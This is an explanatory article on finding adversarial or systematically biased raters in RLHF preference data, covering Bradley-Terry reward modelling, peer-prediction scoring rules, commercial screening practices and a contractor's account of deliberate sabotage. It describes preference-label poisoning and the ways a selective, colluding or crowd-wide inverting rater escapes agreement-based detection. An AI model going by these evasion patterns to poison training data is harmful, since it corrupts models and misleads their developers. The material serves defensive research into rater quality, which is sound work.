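# Detecting adversarial or systematically biased raters in crowdsourced preference data

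## Why is a rater who favours harmful outputs hard to spot?

Developers train AI chatbots partly on raters' judgments of quality. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses, together called a preference pair, and picks the better response. Some raters choose badly because they are careless or misunderstand what makes a response good, and a few may want the model to behave badly. Detecting adversarial or systematically biased raters means identifying them from the choices they submit.

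Developers seldom have an answer key, because they wouldn't need raters if they already knew the better response in every pair. Most methods therefore compare raters with one another. Peer prediction, the most developed family of these methods, scores a rater's choices by their statistical relation to other raters' choices. But a rater who favours harmful outputs can leave a record much like a good rater's.

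### From preference pairs to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters compare responses. Second, if several raters saw the same pair, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the combined judgments to train a reward model, a program that scores any response. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring responses. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, omits the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs.

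Turning choices into scores requires a statistical model, and the usual one dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, describes how it turns comparisons into scores. If two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt have rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a rater picks $a$ is

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

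The probability that a rater chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1.39 wins 80% of the time. The developer trains the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of $\log(1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)})$ over all pairs, where $a$ is the response the rater chose and $b$ is the one they rejected.

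The formula ignores who made each choice, so a saboteur's label carries the same weight as a careful rater's. Random errors fall on both sides and only shrink the estimated gap between two responses, whereas a consistent error pushes the gap in one direction and can reverse it. Lambert warns that subtle, systematic biases pass straight from the data into the model, and that heavy optimisation then amplifies them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that deliberately flipped labels can steer a model towards biased, toxic or harmful output.

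### What a rater believes and what a rater submits

A rater's signal is what they privately believe after examining a pair, and their report is what they submit. The two match if the rater is honest and attentive, but the developer sees only the report. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls the gap between observed behaviour and underlying preference the inversion problem. Tired raters may submit worse labels late in a long session, and raters may give a certain pattern of answers if they think it will benefit them.

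In an invented example, 100 raters each judge 200 preference pairs, 20 of which are about harm. In each pair, either response is equally likely to be the better one. Careful raters pick the better response 80% of the time and make their errors independently.

That last condition is conditional independence: once the right answer to a pair is fixed, knowing that one rater got it wrong does not change the chance that another did. In symbols, if $t$ is the right answer and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are two raters' signals, then

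$$P(s_i, s_j \mid t) = P(s_i \mid t)\,P(s_j \mid t)$$

Two careful raters who are each right on 80% of pairs are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%. The extra 18 points come entirely from both raters judging the same pairs more accurately than chance, which makes it possible to learn about raters by comparing them.

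The condition fails easily. If both raters look up their answers on the same unreliable website, they make the same mistakes. Their agreement then rises above 68%, but this isn't evidence that either judged well.

### Kinds of rater

The table gives the expected record of each kind of rater in the illustrative project. The last column shows how often that rater would agree with a careful rater when both judged the same pair.

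| Rater | What the rater submits | Right out of 200 | Agreement with a careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | The signal | 160 | 68% |
| Random | A coin toss | 100 | 50% |
| Constant | Always the first response | 100 | 50% |
| Inverting | The opposite of the signal on every pair | 40 | 32% |
| Selective | The signal on 180 pairs, its opposite on the 20 about harm | 148 | 64.4% |
| Colluding | Answers that a group fixed beforehand without reading the pairs | 100 | 50% |
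| Honest but biased | The signal, which is wrong on 80% of the pairs about harm | 148 | 64.4% |

The constant rater is the easiest to catch, since 200 identical answers are enough to identify one without comparing raters. A random rater takes more work to catch, but chance-level agreement over 200 pairs is hard to explain if the rater is reading them. The inverting rater is also conspicuous, because laziness doesn't lower agreement to 32%. A rater has to recognise the better response to disagree that reliably with careful people.

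Colluding raters agree with each other on every pair, so they can rank above careful raters on raw agreement. If 30 of the 100 raters in the project collude and the other 70 are careful, a colluder's average agreement with the rest of the pool is about 65%, and a careful rater's is about 63%.

The hardest rater to spot is one who works honestly on nine pairs in ten and picks the worse response only where harm is at stake. Even with a full answer key, this rater's expected number of correct answers on 200 pairs falls only from 160 to 148, and about two in every hundred careful raters would score that low by chance. Without the key, the difference is even harder to detect. The expected number of matches with one careful peer who judged the same pairs drops from 136 to about 129, while chance alone commonly moves that number by six or seven either way. The difference is large on the 20 pairs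 about harm, where this rater would get 4 right and a careful rater would get 16, but to see it, someone must think to separate those pairs from the rest and have some idea of the right answers.

### Why a label does not reveal intent

The selective rater and the honest but biased rater have the same figures in the table because they make the same reports from different signals. On a pair about harm, the selective rater sees which response is better and reports the other. The biased rater sincerely prefers the worse response, perhaps because it is fuller and more obliging, and reports that preference truthfully. Collecting a hundred times as many pairs would establish more firmly that both raters err on harm, but it would not help the developer tell which of them does so deliberately.

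A rater may also choose the harmful response because the instructions ask for it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two kinds of preference data. For one dataset, workers held ordinary conversations with a model and chose the more helpful response at each turn. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful responses and were instructed to choose the more harmful of the two on offer. Roughly 44,000 comparisons are of this second kind. Anyone who received them without the instructions would mistake the workers for adversarial raters.

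Unclear instructions can produce a similar false alarm. *BeaverTails* (2023) collected human judgments on the safety of AI responses. At first, its researchers and raters often disagreed about what counts as a harmless response to a harmful prompt, including how much a response's correctness should count towards its harmlessness and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers traced the disagreement to their own criteria, which were too simple. A change of approach raised agreement by about 15%, and over two months the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to around 90%. If the researchers had dismissed the raters who disagreed with them in the first week, they would have removed people because of a flaw in the criteria.

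Disagreement with the majority is an equally ambiguous sign, because the majority can be wrong. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only helpful and honest responses, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A worker who clicked on the links and marked those responses down would have been right to disagree with many of the other workers. A low agreement rate could therefore indicate either a careful worker or a saboteur.

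This matters most for pairs about harm, where the knowledge needed to judge well may be unevenly spread. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they are able to know, to argue that often only people in the relevant situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. If three raters in a hundred recognise a phrase as a slur against their own group, their reports are probably the best evidence available on that pair, and they are also the outliers. (Some disagreements reflect a difference of values in which neither side has made an error, and there Coyne advises against using agreement as a check at all.)

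### How developers have screened raters

For InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained by RLHF, OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to reproduce the researchers' own preferences. According to Coyne, they used a soft cut-off for raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This checks raters against trusted judgments, meaning labels made by the data collector or a vetted expert.

Anthropic decided not to filter workers by agreement. Bai and colleagues instead assessed how sophisticated and varied the conversations with the model were among their most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to spot-check. They banned a small number of workers for very low-quality data and otherwise hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more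 heavily filtered dataset. When they measured agreement afterwards, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

If two raters are equally accurate and err independently, 63% agreement implies that each is right about 75% of the time, slightly less than the 80% assumed in the illustrative project. With so much ordinary disagreement, a selective rater is hard to distinguish from an honest one. Such a rater could also affect a substantial share of the data, since 20 people produced 80% of it, an average of 4% each. A test of prose style would not screen out an articulate person with bad intentions. The data collection described here comes from a 2022 research project and may not reflect what Anthropic does today.

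Later research teams relied more on agreement. The quality-control team for *BeaverTails* inspected batches of labels and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study in which people judged arguments between AI models, recruited 30 workers and trained them for a week with the correct answers on display. It then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with other workers, along with everyone whose written explanations the researchers had graded as low quality. The two measures ranked workers in much the same order, which is some evidence that low agreement there reflected poor work. But in the illustrative project, removing the bottom quarter would exclude 25 raters even if all 100 were careful, and it might still miss a selective rater with average luck on the other 180 pairs.

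Less public information is available for 2025 and 2026. Lambert calls collecting and processing preference data the most opaque part of the modern training pipeline. Developers and their suppliers agree on detailed instructions that normally stay private, and very few open models are released with both their human preference data and a description of how it was collected. Much of what is known about current commercial practice comes from journalists.

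*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, uses leaked documents to describe how contractors evaluate ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. The written steps help somewhat with detection, because a rater who favours a harmful response must also justify that choice in writing, but a plausible excuse may be enough to avoid suspicion.

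A second layer of contractors checks the work of the first, and they seem to look mainly for raters who let an AI model do the job. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) lists repetitive wording, a fondness for em dashes and suspiciously fast completion among the signs they look for. These reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They must not tell the rater why they are suspicious, and they are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue".

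Companies that supply raters monitor the people as well as the work. Mercor, which hires contractors for AI developers, requires them to install time-tracking software, according to a spokeswoman's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, relayed by Futurism. Raters on Outlier, a platform belonging to the data company Scale AI, can face identity checks and screen monitoring, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Identity checks do address a real problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, so the person who passed the vetting may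 not be the person choosing between responses.

Identity checks and time tracking establish who is working and for how long. A rater with a verified passport who reads every pair carefully, but picks the more harmful response whenever the subject is weapons, would pass both.

### Spam, shortcuts and sabotage in commercial projects

Most of the documented failures involve low effort. Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, describes a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems that was supposed to employ subject experts. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents class as spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT models. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but fluent chatbot text is harder to spot. Raters who all consult the same model also share its mistakes, which breaks conditional independence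 even if they don't collude.

Contractors have continued to use AI for their tasks. Cox's September 2026 article on the dismissals draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted using it and supplied what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. This evidence does not establish how common the practice is, since it counts only people whom reviewers caught.

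Deliberate sabotage is much harder to document. The clearest recent account comes from a fourth contractor in the same article, who had worked on models for several AI companies. This person told Cox that, to sabotage training, they either ignored the responses and chose at random or purposely chose the worst one. The account comes from one anonymous source, with no named employer and no labels to examine, but it is evidence that adversarial raters exist outside theory. It also shows that the same person can mix random and inverted ratings. Someone who did this on every subject would agree with careful raters less often than chance, so even a simple comparison should expose them.

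The contractor doubted that it made much difference, given the hundreds of other people rating too. This is true of errors spread evenly across a large pool. One inverting rater alongside 99 careful ones lowers the rate at which the better response wins from 80% to 79.4%. But the effect depends on how many people judge each kind of pair. If only five raters cover a specialised subject and one of them inverts, the rate falls to 68%, and the reward gap calculated from it with the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75.

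## How can raters be scored without an answer key?

If one of five raters on a specialised subject inverts their answers, a developer without an answer key must find that rater from the five sets of reports alone. The simplest method, plain agreement, gives a rater one point whenever their report matches that of another rater, the peer, on the same pair. In the illustrative project, a careful rater would average 0.68 points per pair and an inverting rater 0.32, so the method separates the two. Plain agreement stops working when one answer is much more common than the other.

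### Why plain agreement favours the popular answer

Suppose the same raters label single responses as harmful or harmless, 90% of the responses are harmless, and careful raters are still right 80% of the time. Two careful raters still agree on 68% of responses. Careful raters answer "harmless" 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so someone who marks everything harmless without reading it agrees with them on 74% of responses and gets a higher score than a careful rater.

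Careful raters also have a reason not to report harm. Harmful responses are so rare here that when a careful rater thinks a response is harmful, there is only a 31% chance that it is, and a 62% chance that a peer will call it harmless. A rater who earns points only for matching a peer therefore does better by answering "harmless", and the developer loses the reports that matter most.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that even a balanced question can lead all raters to give the same answer. Raters form finer impressions than two labels can express, so each needs a cut-off above which to answer "high". In the paper's example, an impression is the sum of a quality that all raters perceive and a private error, each with a standard normal distribution, and the designer asks raters to answer "high" above 0.1. A rater whose impression is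 0.11 estimates only a 48% chance that a peer's is above 0.1, and so answers "low". When such raters switch, the effective cut-off rises to perhaps 0.13, which gives raters just above that the same reason to switch. This continues until everyone answers "low" whatever they see.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced peer prediction as a remedy for this problem. Their method pays a rater for how well their report predicts the peer's report, which is different from paying for a match. It has three steps:

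1. The rater submits a report as usual.
2. The developer already knows how common each answer is and how accurate raters are. From these figures and the rater's report, the developer calculates the probability of each report the peer might make.
3. The developer looks up the peer's actual report and pays the rater according to the probability that the forecast gave it.

The payment in the third step follows a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome. The rater receives ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the peer's report had a forecast probability of 0.9, and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it had a probability of 0.1. The developer can add a constant to make every payment positive, or multiply the payments by a positive constant to compensate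 raters for careful work, without changing which report has the highest expected payment.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones, so 65% of experiences are good overall. A buyer who has had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer had a good one. Under plain agreement, this buyer should lie. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected payments are

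$$\text{honest report: } 0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69$$

$$\text{false report: } 0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75$$

The honest report pays the buyer more, even though they expect the peer to disagree, because the false report would commit them to a forecast of 71% when they believe 54%.

This calculation assumes that the peer is honest, so it guarantees only that honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which no rater can raise their expected payment by changing only their own strategy, given what they can infer from their own signal about other people's. Reporting a good experience every time, regardless of the product, is also an equilibrium here, and buyers earn more in it. The peer always gives the report that was forecast at 71%, so each buyer receives ln 0.71 = −0.34, whereas honest buyers average −0.63.

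The method also depends on a known prior, meaning that the developer and all the raters must share the same figures for how common each answer is and how signals arise. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these from past ratings. In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, objected that this is circular. If past raters were honest without special payments, the developer has no problem to solve, and if they weren't, their ratings cannot reveal the prior. Witkowski and Parkes instead ask each rater to forecast a peer's report twice, before and after seeing the item, and infer the rater's signal from the direction in which the forecast moves. (The Bayesian truth serum, another family of methods, also asks raters to predict other people's answers.)

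### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

A developer with many tasks needs neither the prior nor the forecasts. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a bonus-penalty score, which measures how much more often two raters' labels match when they label the same response than when they label different ones. Raters who read the responses score above zero, while lazy raters who mark everything harmless score zero because their labels match just as often in both cases.

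To calculate it, the developer takes a pair that both the rater and the peer judged, and awards one point if their reports match. The developer then takes the rater's report on a second pair and the peer's report on a third, and deducts one point if those match. In symbols,

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[x_b = y_b] - \mathbf{1}[x_p = y_q]$$

where $x$ stands for the rater's reports, $y$ for the peer's, $b$ for the pair they share, and $p$ and $q$ for the two other pairs. Each bracket counts 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't. A single comparison yields 1, 0 or −1, and the developer averages over many of them.

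In the illustrative project, either response is equally likely to be better, so reports on different pairs match half the time. Against a careful peer, the expected scores are:

| Rater | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Random or constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Inverting | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Selective | 0.644 | 0.50 | 0.144 |
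| Honest but biased | 0.644 | 0.50 | 0.144 |

More generally, if the rater is right with probability $p$ and the peer with probability $q$, and both answers are equally common, the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

A rater's score rises linearly with their accuracy as long as their peers are right more than half the time. If the peers are right exactly half the time, every rater scores zero.

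The deduction also corrects the ranking in the labelling example where 90% of responses are harmless. The rater who marks everything harmless matches careful peers 74% of the time, whether they label the same response or different ones, and so scores 0. Two careful raters match on 68% of shared responses and about 61.5% of different ones, so they score 0.065. That is little more than a third of the earlier 0.18, although their accuracy is the same. A developer who compared raw scores across subjects would wrongly conclude that raters on the subject with more uneven labels were worse.

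Dasgupta and Ghosh studied raters who choose both how hard to work and what to report. They proved that under their scoring rule, working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any rater more. A crowd that always gives the same answer earns nothing. The proofs assume that effort makes every rater right more than half the time, and that tasks look alike until a rater starts on them.

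The guarantee is weaker if raters' impressions are more fine-grained than the labels. Frongillo and colleagues find that bonus-penalty payments no longer push everyone towards one answer, at least under some conditions on the impressions. But in many cases only one cut-off between labels is an equilibrium, and it depends on how the impressions are distributed. If a developer's guidelines set a different cut-off between harmful and harmless, the payments will give raters an incentive to depart from them.

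### From agreement to information

The bonus-penalty score was designed for questions with two answers. On a five-point scale, if one rater answers "slightly better" and a peer answers "much better", their answers don't match, even though they probably reflect the same judgment. Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement mechanism (2016) extends the score to such cases. The developer works out which combinations of reports tend to occur together, then awards and deducts points for those combinations instead of for exact matches.

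The delta matrix records them. For a rater's answer $a$ and a peer's answer $b$,

$$\Delta(a,b) = P(a,b) - P(a)\,P(b)$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often the two answers occur together on the same task, and $P(a)\,P(b)$ is how often they would coincide by chance. A positive entry marks a combination that earns a point on a shared task and costs a point across different tasks. For two careful raters in the illustrative project, the matrix is:

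| | Peer picks the first response | Peer picks the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater picks the first response | 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
| Rater picks the second response | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 | 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 |

Only matching answers have positive entries, so correlated agreement is the same as the bonus-penalty score in this case. A rater's expected score is the sum of the positive entries, 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Half the sum of all four entries, ignoring their signs, gives the same number:

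$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a,b} |\Delta(a,b)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.18$$

This quantity is the total-variation mutual information between the two raters' reports. It measures how much their joint behaviour differs from that of two unrelated raters.

When an inverting rater is paired with a careful peer, every sign in the matrix flips, so matching answers have entries of −0.09 and opposite answers +0.09. The total-variation mutual information ignores signs, so it is still 0.18. The correlated agreement score depends on whose reports the developer used to build the matrix. The inverting rater scores −0.18 if those reports came from careful raters. If they were the inverting rater's own, disagreement earns points and the rater scores 0.18, as much as a careful one.

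Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, explains the principle behind such scores, which comes from earlier work with Grant Schoenebeck. The developer pays each rater the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, using a measure that a rater cannot raise by tampering with their own signal. This property is the data-processing inequality. If $X$ is the rater's signal, $Y$ is the peer's report, and the rater produces a report $\hat{X}$ from $X$ without any other knowledge of $Y$, then

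$$I(\hat{X};Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

For example, if a careful rater replaces half of their answers with coin tosses, their agreement with a careful peer falls from 68% of pairs to 59%, and the total-variation mutual information halves to 0.09. The only changes that don't lower the mutual information are those that another person could undo, such as swapping the two labels throughout, which is what an inverting rater does.

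Earlier information-based payments achieved their full guarantee only with infinitely many tasks, but Kong's own measure needs as few as four when there are two possible answers. The developer splits the tasks into two batches, counts how often each combination of two raters' answers occurs in each batch, and multiplies the determinants of the two resulting tables. In Kong's worked example, two raters tend to give opposite answers, the determinants are −6 and −4, and the rater receives +24. Kong intends this, because people with opposite tastes in restaurants can be equally informative about them. However, multiplying the determinants also removes the negative sign that would have exposed sabotage to the developer.

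Kong also proves that, given conditional independence and at least three informative raters, differences in raters' expected scores are proportional to differences in the quality of their reports. Quality here means how much the reports reveal about the hidden right answers. An inverting rater's reports reveal as much as a careful rater's, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Information measures therefore detect lazy raters, but detecting raters who invert their answers also requires the direction of agreement. That direction is measured against the other raters, so it misleads when most of them invert. If 60 of the 100 raters inverted every answer and the other 40 were careful, an inverting rater's average bonus-penalty score against the rest of the pool would be about +0.03 and a careful rater's about −0.04. Averaging over subjects can also hide the direction. On the 20 pairs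 about harm, a selective rater's reports have 0.18 total-variation mutual information, the same as a careful rater's, but they point in the wrong direction. Over all 200 pairs, the direction looks right, and the only sign of the problem is a score of 0.144 instead of a careful rater's 0.18.

### Why a crowd that relabels every answer earns as much

Researchers call a scoring method informed-truthful if honest reporting by everyone meets three conditions. It must be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, it must pay every rater at least as much as any other combination of strategies, and it must pay strictly more than any combination in which the raters' reports are unrelated to one another, as when everyone tosses coins.

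The phrase "at least as much" covers the case where every rater swaps the labels, which gives the same score as honest reporting. If all 100 raters in the project reported the worse response as the better one, the same reports would still match. Agreement would stay at 68% on shared pairs and 50% across different ones, and each rater would still score 0.18. The workers whom Anthropic instructed to choose the more harmful response would have scored as high as equally accurate workers choosing the less harmful one.

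Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge this second equilibrium but consider it unnatural and risky, because a rater who inverts alone loses money. They add that it pays less than honesty once some raters always report truthfully. A whole crowd is unlikely to conspire to invert its answers, but a form with its two buttons mislabelled would have the same effect.

No scoring formula can distinguish raters who are all honest from raters who all flip their answers if it uses only their reports. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) note this limit in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, but add that one extra fact, such as which answer is really more common, may be enough. For example, a developer who knew that most responses were harmless would notice if 74% of the labels were "harmful". That check doesn't work for preference pairs shown in random order, because the first response should win half the time whether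 the raters are honest or not.

Raters who learn from their payments do not necessarily become honest. Feng and colleagues studied pairs of raters who adjust their behaviour according to what each strategy has earned so far. They proved that, for a broad family of such learning rules, both raters eventually settle on the same strategy, either honesty or flipping their answers.

### Do paid raters behave as the theory predicts?

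*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. It tested a payment rule by Jurca and Faltings that includes Miller and colleagues' method as a special case. Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played 861 games built around a Halloween story.

In each round, a group of children visits one of two kinds of house with equal probability. One kind gives out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, while the other gives out M&M's 70% of the time. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks every child which sweet they got and pays them by comparing their claims. The players knew these probabilities and could see the payment table, and the instructions made clear that they could claim either sweet.

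Groups of three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each one. On top of a base payment of $1, they received their average payoff as a bonus. A comparison group played alone for a fixed $0.90. The experiment tried four peer-prediction rules:

| Payment rule | Payoff if all are honest | Payoff if all give one answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
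| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, and at most 5% with everyone honest |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either sweet | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, and under 4% with everyone honest |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone honest; 20% of players were honest throughout |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone honest; 16% of players were honest throughout |
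| Fixed pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

The first two results are what we would expect from players who care only about their earnings, because they earned more by lying together than by being honest. In the second game, the players coordinated without talking by settling on gummy bears. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and players said in an exit survey that they chose them for that reason.

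The results under the fourth rule are more troubling for the theory. This rule removed the reward for blind agreement, so a group in which everyone gave the same answer earned less than a third of what an honest group would have earned. Players avoided uniform answers, but they didn't become honest. By the end, more than a quarter of them had settled on always claiming M&M's, even though their groups as a whole rarely did.

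In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) replied that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that the experimenters showed players the payoffs but didn't encourage them to tell the truth, which a real surveyor would do. They also redesigned the payments so that honesty earns strictly more than any other equilibrium. That improves the theory, but the players under the fourth rule did not respond to a similar advantage.

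The point about effort is stronger. Gao and colleagues accept that their result may depend on honesty being as easy as strategic play. A player who has received a gummy bear already knows the honest answer, but a rater has to read two long responses to find it. A rater on fixed pay can skip the reading, and this experiment could not measure that temptation. The players on fixed pay also could not see anyone else's claims, so the comparison changed two things at once. The same people played together round after round and had time to learn each other's habits, so Gao and colleagues recommend reshuffling the groups in future experiments.

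None of the four rules was the bonus-penalty score, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to it. But it gives developers a reason to be careful about publishing a payment table, because players who would probably have told the truth for a flat fee began looking for a better strategy once they had a formula to study.

### Raters who do not want the payment

The players in that experiment wanted the money, and the theorems assume that every rater does too. A saboteur may care more about the trained model than about the fee. Miller and colleagues consider a milder version of this problem, in which a restaurant owner's friends review the restaurant. They propose multiplying the payments until honesty is worth more to the reviewer than lying.

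The size of the multiplier depends on how much a saboteur values the damage, which the developer doesn't know. In the illustrative project, inverting an answer lowers a rater's expected score on that pair by 0.36, from 0.18 to −0.18. At one dollar per point, a saboteur loses 36 cents for each inverted label, and anyone who values the damage at 50 cents will still do it. The selective rater inverts only the 20 pairs about harm, which costs $7.20 out of expected earnings of $36.

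The selective rater also violates an assumption made in many of the proofs that each rater follows the same strategy on every task. Kong considers this assumption reasonable when raters receive tasks in independent random orders, because they then have no reason to treat the fifth task differently from the fiftieth. But random ordering doesn't stop a selective rater from choosing a strategy after reading each prompt.

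A developer can still calculate the scores without basing anyone's pay on them. Kong distinguishes between encouraging honest reports and evaluating reports already submitted, and detection is a case of the latter. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction for both purposes, to train and evaluate language models where strong supervision is unavailable. In evaluation, a clearly negative bonus-penalty score is evidence of inversion whatever the rater's motives, provided that most peers are careful and make their errors independently.

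A reliable score takes many comparisons, because each one yields only 1, 0 or −1 and two careful raters regularly disagree. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, by Shnayder and Parkes, simulated several methods on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX. Variability of scores was one of its main criteria, partly because erratic scores are unfair to the people being scored. A high score can also come from collusion. If two raters agree on a varied list of answers beforehand, their answers match every time on shared pairs and half the time when the pairs are different, so they score 0.50 against each other, nearly three times as much as two careful raters.

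## How is the scoring adapted to pairwise preferences?

The bonus-penalty score estimates chance agreement from reports on different tasks, so it needs tasks to be interchangeable, meaning that the answer to one carries no information about the answer to another. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt violate this requirement. For three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, a rater who prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ will very probably prefer $a$ to $c$.

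Suppose raters never err and all six orders of the three responses are equally likely. A rater and a peer both prefer $a$ to $b$, which earns the rater one point before the deduction. If the deduction uses the peer's report on an unrelated prompt, it averages half a point, and the rater scores 0.50. If it uses the peer's comparison of $a$ with $c$, it averages two-thirds of a point, because a response preferred to one alternative is more likely to be preferred to another, and the score drops to 0.33. Listing $c$ before $a$ on the form would raise it to 0.67. Equally honest raters would therefore get different scores depending on which pairs the program drew.

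### Checking a comparison against a third response

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this overlap into the basis of the score. Their mechanism needs three responses to a prompt and three raters, each of whom judges one pair:

1. Rater $i$, whose score the developer wants, compares $a$ with $b$.
2. Rater $j$ compares $c$ with $b$.
3. Rater $k$ compares $c$ with $a$.

Each report is 1 if the rater prefers the first response named and −1 if they prefer the second. Rater $i$ then receives

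$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

The product of two reports is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so rater $i$ gains by matching $j$ and loses by matching $k$. The payment is always 2, 0 or −2. The idea is that if $a$ is better than $b$, then $a$ is probably a strong response and $b$ a weak one, so $c$ is more likely to beat $b$ than to beat $a$.

In the error-free case, three orders remain possible once rater $i$ has seen that $a$ is better than $b$:

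| True order, best first | Report of $j$ ($c$ against $b$) | Report of $k$ ($c$ against $a$) | Payment for honesty | Payment for inverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$, $a$, $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$, $c$, $b$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The third response beats $b$ with probability 2/3 and beats $a$ with probability 1/3. An honest report therefore scores 2/3 on average, and an inverted report scores −2/3 on average.

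All of the payment comes from the middle row, where $c$ falls between the other two. There, an inverted report completes a cycle ($b$ over $a$, $a$ over $c$, $c$ over $b$), which is the only pattern that costs a rater 2. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when the other two raters are honest, the report with the highest expected payment is also the one most likely to keep the three reports free of cycles.

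Rating errors shrink the payments. If careful raters are right 80% of the time on every pair, as in the illustrative project, each expected product is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A careful rater then averages 0.24 and an inverting rater averages −0.24.

### What the guarantee assumes about errors

The proof depends on strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on how raters' errors vary with the gap between two responses. If raters prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, each more than half the time, then they must prefer $a$ to $c$ more often than they prefer $a$ to $b$ or $b$ to $c$. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition because its reward gaps add up. For example, if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each 80% of the time, then $a$ beats $c$ 94% of the time.

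The condition matters because it guarantees what Chen and colleagues call uniform dominance. Whatever rater $i$ sees, rater $j$ must be more likely than rater $k$ to submit the same report:

$$P(s_j = 1 \mid s_i = 1) > P(s_k = 1 \mid s_i = 1)$$

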